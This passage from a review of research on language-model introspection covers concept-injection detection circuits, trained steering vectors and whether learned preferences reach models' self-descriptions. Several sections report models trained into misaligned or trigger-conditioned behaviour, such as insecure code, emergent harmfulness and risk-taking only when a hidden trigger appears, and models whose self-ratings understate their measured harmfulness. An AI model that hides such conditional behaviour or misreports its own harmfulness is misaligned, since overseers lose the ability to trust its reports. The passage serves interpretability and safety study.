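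On 100 other concepts, the best version of this vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without adding false alarms. The share of injections the model both detected and named rose by 54.7 points.

Because the vector is the same on every run, it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected or which one. That information has to come from the injection and the model's existing processing, so the model must have been able to use much more of it than its ordinary answers suggested.

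The vector also changed the route to the answer, with the top gate contributing less and features in the last few layers contributing more. For bread, the team traced a path from a food feature in layer 37, through features for sentence structure and question-and-answer structure, to a feature in layer 60 that responds to words just before "yes". If the vector had only switched the gates off, the model should have raised false alarms, as it did when the team suppressed the gates directly. Gemma therefore seems to have ways besides the gates to tell the two kinds of trial apart and report an injection.

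### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues traced the mechanism in three smaller models. In their task, the model must give the label of the altered word among ten, or answer "none". They read the answer from the model's scores for the first token, so text the model has already written can't influence the answer, and no other model has to grade it. They used digits, letters and number words as labels, both in order and shuffled.

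The models did far better than the 10% expected from picking a position at random, but these accuracies overstate how well they locate concepts in general, because the team searched each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts the model located best.

Two controls test simpler explanations. When the concept word replaced a word in the text, without any injection, the models named its position only 1–11% of the time, so an out-of-place word isn't enough to explain the result. Random vectors of the same length did no better. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to particular concepts rather than to every disturbance.

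The control with random vectors is less convincing than it looks, because the team screened the concepts, but not the random vectors, for success. In a sample of low-scoring concepts, Qwen3-4B located the concept 1.7% of the time, close to its 0.8% for random vectors. The gap was larger in the other two models. Llama-3.1-8B located 21.0% of the low-scoring concepts and 6.7% of the random vectors, while Gemma-3-12B located 18.3% and none.

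To find the components responsible, the team looked at attention heads. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which score the earlier positions separately and copy different information from them. The team swapped heads' outputs at the last position of the prompt between runs with and without an injection:

z′ = z<sub>clean</sub> + m (z<sub>injected</sub> − z<sub>clean</sub>)

For each head, *m* is 1 if the team swaps its output and 0 if not. The team used an automated search to find the 32 middle-layer heads that together had the most effect on whether the model named a position, and called them *gate heads*. In runs without an injection, Gemma named a position 12.2% of the time. Replacing the gate heads' outputs with those from runs with an injection raised this to 62.6%. A separate search for the opposite swap, which removes the injection's effect from 32 heads, found a partly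 overlapping set. Swapping those heads could make a model answer "none" despite an injection. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect.

One or two *router heads* in a later layer influence which position the model names. They attend to the token just after the altered word. When the team made them attend to the token after a different word instead, that word's label became the most common answer in all three models, averaged across label types.

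The team then ran the model without an injection, but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another.

| Average over six kinds of label | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the altered position | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| Correctly answered "none" | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
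| Answered "none" despite an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, with gate heads reset and router heads still carrying a position | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Crossed: named the router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Crossed: named the gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

In the crossed runs, the answer to "where?" mostly matches the position carried by the router heads. But once the gate heads are reset, that position does little to restore a report. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't translate the injection directly into a label, since it can have the location available and still output "none".

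They also looked at why some concepts are easier to locate. An attention head scores an earlier position by comparing a "key" *k* from that position with a "query" *q* from the current one:

score = k · q / √dimension

An injection changes the key, but it changes the attention score only to the extent that the change in the key aligns with the query. In the gate heads, the main change to the keys was 1.08–1.22 times as large for easily located concepts as for the others, while the query responded to it 1.20–1.80 times as strongly. So whether a model reports a change depends on both the size of the change and how strongly the heads respond to it.

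### Why one study finds attention unimportant

Macar and colleagues could disable a whole layer's attention with little effect on detection, while Zou and colleagues could change most answers by swapping 32 attention heads. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there an injected thought? | Which of ten words changed, if any? |
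| Where they add the vector | Layer 37 of 62, including where the answer forms | In the first few layers, at one earlier word |
| Main models | Gemma3-27B | Three models with 4–12 billion parameters |
| How they test attention | One layer at a time | 32 heads together |
| How they test MLPs | By layer and by feature | Not tested |

Which components are involved probably depends most on where the vector is added. In Lindsey's protocol, which Macar and colleagues followed, the vector is already present at the position where the model forms its answer, so an MLP there can respond to it without information from other positions. In the ten-word task, the altered word comes earlier in the prompt, and only attention can move information between positions, so some attention heads had to be involved. It is more surprising that one group of heads affects whether the model names a position and another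 affects which position it names.

Each study's methods also make it better at finding one kind of component. If several layers carry the same signal, disabling one changes little because the others still carry it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that attention layers may contribute collectively even though no single head is critical. Zou and colleagues searched for combinations of heads, which can reveal components that carry the same signal, but they didn't study MLPs. Zou and colleagues also object that Macar and colleagues' features come from a trained substitute that may not match the original computation exactly.

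The findings are therefore compatible. Attention could bring evidence of a change to the final position, where MLPs turn it into a decision about whether to say "No". However, the word "gate" refers to components with different roles. Gemma's gate features produce a denial unless something suppresses them, while the gate heads carry a signal that helps the model name a position. Researchers could test whether both belong to one circuit by swapping groups of heads and resetting MLP features in the same model on both tasks.

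### From injections to ordinary reports

Lindsey points out that models never encounter concept injection in training, so the components that detect it must have developed for some other purpose. If they developed to monitor the model's own processing, they might also support reports about ordinary states. But they could instead have developed to handle surprising text or to decide when to answer "no", and neither study identifies what they normally do.

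The injections are also unusually strong. Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as long as the activation they changed. Injections this strong can leave lasting traces even in an untrained network. In Rubin and colleagues' networks with random weights, a classifier identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. An ordinary intermediate result, such as the estimate near 92 that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes when adding 36 and 59, may not leave a trace that is as easy to detect.

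Even if the circuits respond to ordinary states, the reports they support contain little information. Gemma's gates affect a yes-or-no answer, and the router heads help choose among ten positions. To explain how it added two numbers, a model would have to report the intermediate results and how it combined them. Neither study found components that do this.

The trained vector offers a more direct test, because Macar and colleagues checked whether it improved other kinds of self-knowledge, and it made two of them worse. Gemma recognised text that someone else had written into its replies 36.3% of the time without the vector and 16.1% with it. When a planted hint changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, Gemma mentioned the hint in 37.5% of cases without the vector and 21.5% with it on one benchmark, and in 44.6% and 19.4% on another. The vector also made its responses about half as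 long, so the short answers used in training may have taught it to skip explanations. Broader training might avoid this, but here the vector greatly improved Gemma's reports of injections without improving its reports of what had influenced its ordinary answers.

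## Do preferences learned from examples reach a model's self-description?

A preference learned in training affects a model's ordinary choices, unlike an injected concept. Researchers can therefore use learned preferences to test whether the states that produce those choices also affect what the model says about itself.

### Habits that nobody described

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without stating what the habit was. One set of examples taught a model to prefer risky gambles to safer options. When they asked the model in a separate conversation how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", in an exchange Lindsey quotes. Macar and colleagues mention another of these models, which was trained on insecure code and could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

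In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the experiments on open models. In one, the model learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word without writing the word itself. The table shows the share of answers that described the trained habit correctly, first for an ordinary adapter on every layer and then for the smallest possible adapter on a single layer.

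| Trained habit | Example question | Ordinary adapter | Smallest adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same | 68% | 56% |

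In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change when their behaviour does. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which is known to make models harmful in unrelated ways, and then trained them again on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, measured harmfulness averaged 0.71 after the first training and 0.43 after the second, while the models' ratings of their own harmfulness averaged 0.62 and then 0.14. The self-ratings fell much further than measured harmfulness, especially in the two smaller models, so anyone relying on them would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

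Shenoy and colleagues call this untrained ability to describe a habit unreliable, and its cause is also unclear. Betley's team acknowledged that causal bypassing could explain the descriptions. This is hard to rule out when the answer is a single word such as "risky", because many processes could produce that word.

### Weights that nobody stated

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for self-descriptions that are much harder to produce by association. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each agent a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not use common sense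 to guess his preference.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent, 5,000 in all. The examples contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they showed the models two options and asked them to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without saying which option they preferred, so the models had no earlier choices to infer the weights from.

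| Correlation with the weights behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The random weights used to make the training examples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original model, without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models in the last row were trained to report the weights of half the agents and then tested on the other half. People also have trouble saying what drives their choices, and the best result for them that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

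The practice also helped with 100 new agents for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of access, because common sense about what people like could guide both the choices and the reports. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to use the scale. Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour in safety tests. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had practised on, but improved little elsewhere. The training also changed that behaviour, so a model partly described what it used to do.

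### Choosing between two washing machines

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders examine GPT-4o's activations, so nobody could check how its reports came about. Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained adapters on the choices of 100 characters. One character is Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. His utility for a machine *x* is

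U(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> · (x<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup>) / (a<sub>i</sub><sup>max</sup> − a<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup>)

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the machine's value on attribute *i*, such as its noise in decibels, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is Gregor's weight on that attribute. The fraction rescales each attribute so that the lowest value in its range is 0 and the highest is 1.

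Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gregor gives noise a weight of +100 and price a weight of −40, and that the two machines are the same in the other three attributes.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, from 40 to 80 decibels | 48, or 0.20 on the scale | 72, or 0.80 on the scale |
| Price, from $300 to $1,100 | $500, or 0.25 on the scale | $900, or 0.75 on the scale |
| Noise × 100 | 20 | 80 |
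| Price × −40 | −10 | −30 |
| Utility from these two attributes | 10 | 50 |

Gregor picks machine B, the louder and more expensive of the two. The training example contains only the two descriptions and the answer "B". To report Gregor's preferences accurately, the model would have to write that he strongly prefers louder machines and moderately prefers cheaper ones, although it has never read this anywhere.

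For each character there are then three sets of five weights. The target weights *p* generated the training examples. The behavioural weights p̂ are the ones that best fit the model's own choices, which the team estimated with logistic regression. The reported weights p̃ are the average of what the model says over 24 prompts. Two correlations compare them:

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

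Decision performance measures whether the model learned what Gregor wants, while faithfulness measures whether the model's report matches its own choices, even if those choices are wrong. For example, if a model mistakenly learned that Gregor hates noise, chose quiet machines for him and reported that noise counted against a machine, its report would be faithful.

### Accurate reports can come much later than good choices

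Atkinson and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model only on choices, and it learned to choose well long before it could say what it based its choices on. At checkpoint 1000, a copy saved partway through training, its decision performance was 0.82 but its faithfulness was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance rose to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83.

A rise this large is not typical. The team tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness. In an earlier run with standard settings, the same model only began to regain the moderate faithfulness it had before training, when common sense presumably guided both its choices and its reports. The Qwen result therefore shows that training on choices can produce accurate reports, but not how often it does.

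The smaller Qwen models all eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but faithfulness fell below zero in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When faithfulness is negative, a model's reports tend to describe an attribute as counting in an option's favour when its choices treat that attribute as a drawback. This is more surprising than a score near zero, which would mean the reports were unrelated to the choices, and the team has no firm explanation for it.

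The team also trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, reached both a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8 in the same run. Every other run with a decision performance of at least 0.9 had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. Faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low, so the late jump may be peculiar to Qwen. But both families show that a model can act on a preference very consistently without being able to report it.

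### Early enough to be read

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the network stores the preference. Before this training starts, a model already has some layers that put preferences into words. If the adapter adds Gregor's liking for noise before those layers, they can use it. If the adapter adds it after them, the preference can still change the answer from "A" to "B", but too late for those layers to put it into words.

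To locate the preferences, the team removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either the bottom or the top of the 64-layer network, and checked when the choices and reports stopped matching the target weights. This happened five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. The larger Gemma model showed a similar shift towards earlier layers in its faithful run.

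This comparison can't show that the earlier location made the reports accurate, because checkpoint 3000 also had three times as much training. A second experiment controlled the location directly. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and never became faithful when the team trained all of them, so they trained only the first *k* and froze the rest. When *k* was 10, 15 or 20, the model became much more faithful than when later layers could also change, and its decision performance still reached at least 0.75.

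Training fewer layers also means training fewer weights, which might have improved faithfulness for some other reason. To check this, the team froze the first layers and trained the later ones. Faithfulness was then about zero or negative, however many layers they froze. So the improvement depended on which layers were trained, and limiting where training could store a preference made the model better at reporting it. This is the best evidence for the storage account, though it comes from one size of one model.

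The negative scores may have a related cause. When training could change the later layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the model's faithfulness became negative in much the same way. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that training can build a faithful version of a preference in early layers and a misleading one in late layers, and that the smaller models have only the misleading one.

When the team let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in text before it answered, the early slump in faithfulness largely disappeared, although the training had involved no reasoning. They tested this in a single run and don't explain it. Writing may let information from late layers re-enter the network through its first layer, as part of the text. The model might also imagine a few choices and work out the weights from them, as an outsider would. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned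 In-Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern for information that a model picks up from a prompt. The activations can contain the information without the model being able to use it flexibly, and models that reason in text partly overcome this. Among other remedies, the paper suggests making the information available to earlier layers.

Atkinson and colleagues say they don't know why training moves a preference to earlier layers in some runs. The findings also don't identify the mechanism that reads the preference. If the J-space is a shared format for reasoning and report, a preference might have to be represented there before the model can state it, but the team didn't look for the preferences in the J-space.

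### The same components for choosing and reporting

Even a preference stored in the right place could affect the choice and the report through separate routes. To test whether the two tasks use the same components, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair was added to the unfaithful checkpoint and the other to the faithful one. The team kept only pairs in which both adapters made good choices but one had a faithfulness below 0.3 and the other above 0.9.

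They then scored how much each component of an adapter contributed to a task:

a = Σ<sub>t</sub> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> δ<sub>t</sub> · ∂L/∂(βδ<sub>t</sub>) dβ

Here δ<sub>t</sub> is what the component adds to the network at position *t*, and β scales the whole adapter from off (0) to full strength (1). *L* measures how far the model's predictions are from those at full strength. A component gets a large score if turning it up greatly reduces *L*. The calculation gives one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting, and their cosine similarity is high if the same components matter in both tasks.

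The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing, which is eleven layers too late to affect the reporting computation at layer 38.

These scores only estimate the effect of changing a component, so the team also changed components directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other task. A faithful adapter needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than an unfaithful one to recover the same share of its full effect. This experiment comes close to the causal test for a grounded report because it switches on the learned preference itself.

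The method does not need anyone to understand the report, so in principle it could check a statement whose truth nobody can verify, but it is far from ready for that. The similarity scores of the faithful models varied widely and overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones, so the scores are better for separating groups of models than for classifying a single model. Every faithful model was also built on the later checkpoint, so the higher similarity might come from something else that changed between the checkpoints. The team partly addressed this by comparing the 100 original characters within checkpoint 1000, where some reports were much more accurate than others. Characters with higher similarity tended to get more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 0.38.

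Some faithful models had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a correct confabulator, whose reports are true but do not depend on the preference behind its choices.

### A stored fact or a look at the decision?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* calls Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but the paper's doubt about stored self-knowledge applies to this experiment too. The model might be retrieving a stored fact about itself, as a person might say "I'm a vegetarian" without observing themselves choose lunch. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

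A report can be grounded even if it draws on a stored fact. The model might store Gregor's liking for noise once and use it both to choose machines for him and to describe him, so that changing it would change the choice and the report together. The report would be ungrounded if the model stored its description of Gregor separately from its tendency to choose loud machines for him. Atkinson and colleagues' results favour shared storage for the faithful models, since the parts of the model that drive the choices also contribute substantially to the reports.

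However, a model can report a stored preference without making or monitoring any particular decision. The weights describe how the model generally chooses for Gregor, so they would not let it report something unusual that affected one decision, such as a hint in the prompt. The experiments also don't show how the network multiplies the weights by the attributes and compares the totals. A model could report Gregor's weights perfectly and still be unable to describe how it uses them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku could add but couldn't explain how it did so.

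These reports may also not be about the model at all. The model is prompted to imagine that it is Gregor or Macbeth, so it could have learned a fact about a character and used it both to choose for him and to describe him. That would still be a mechanism linking reports to behaviour, but a model that can describe 100 characters' tastes this way need not have comparable access to its own. Betley's questions are about the model itself, so they avoid this difficulty.

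### One direction for both tasks

Betley's results have a simpler explanation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how models draw conclusions that are only implicit in their training examples. They trained Gemma 3 12B to prefer risky or safe options and examined what an adapter on one layer added to the network. The adapter added almost the same direction everywhere, even while the model read a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, so training had in effect produced a steering vector.

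The vector from a model trained to play safe resembled the directions for words such as "cautious" and "lowering". A single vector trained from scratch, with no adapter, also made the model act on the trained preference and describe itself as having it. Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code and the word game, where one vector reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on the model's self-descriptions.

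On this account, a vector for risk makes the model more likely both to pick a gamble and to write "risk" when asked which it prefers. The model doesn't need to examine its preference to do either. Lindsey instead thinks the vector's success suggests that models notice a learned tendency through something like the process that detects injected concepts. On both readings, the description depends on the vector and so passes the bare causal test. They differ on whether the model notices the tendency or just expresses it in another form, as when stimulating "love" makes a model say that it is thinking about love.

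One result favours the simpler reading. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then asked whether it had such a trigger. It followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but described the rule worse than it had before training. A single vector can express "riskier", but a push towards risk doesn't express the condition that the trigger must be present. The full adapters also failed this test, however. Betley's team had better results with a similar task, so models may be able to report some conditional habits.

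A different vector for each name could explain the reports about 100 characters, but a single constant vector couldn't, because it would push the model the same way for Gregor and Macbeth. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by training the model on the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, such as one that multiplied by three and added two. Adding a vector only at the name was enough for the model to describe the function, though this worked in early layers and did poorly in late ones. With an adapter on every layer, the model could describe almost nothing it had learned, while an adapter on one early layer worked well. This matches what Atkinson and colleagues found when they froze the upper layers of Qwen3-14B. Depth therefore seems to matter on the simpler account too, since the vector has to be added before whatever part of the model turns it into words.

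But a model's choices and self-descriptions do not always share a direction. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters while the models played gambling games or filled in personality questionnaires. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the gambling in none. Vectors made from the models' own gambling choices changed the gambling in all 16 tests and had little effect on the answers. The two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles. By adding one and subtracting the other, the team could usually make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more, or the reverse.

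These models may have had no general preference for risk to report. A vector made from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it probably represented something like "turn over more cards". The examples in Betley's experiment covered many kinds of risky choice, and the easiest way to fit them all may be to strengthen one general representation of risk, which the model can already put into words. Learning a habit in a single game doesn't require strengthening that representation, so the model can gamble heavily while describing itself as careful.
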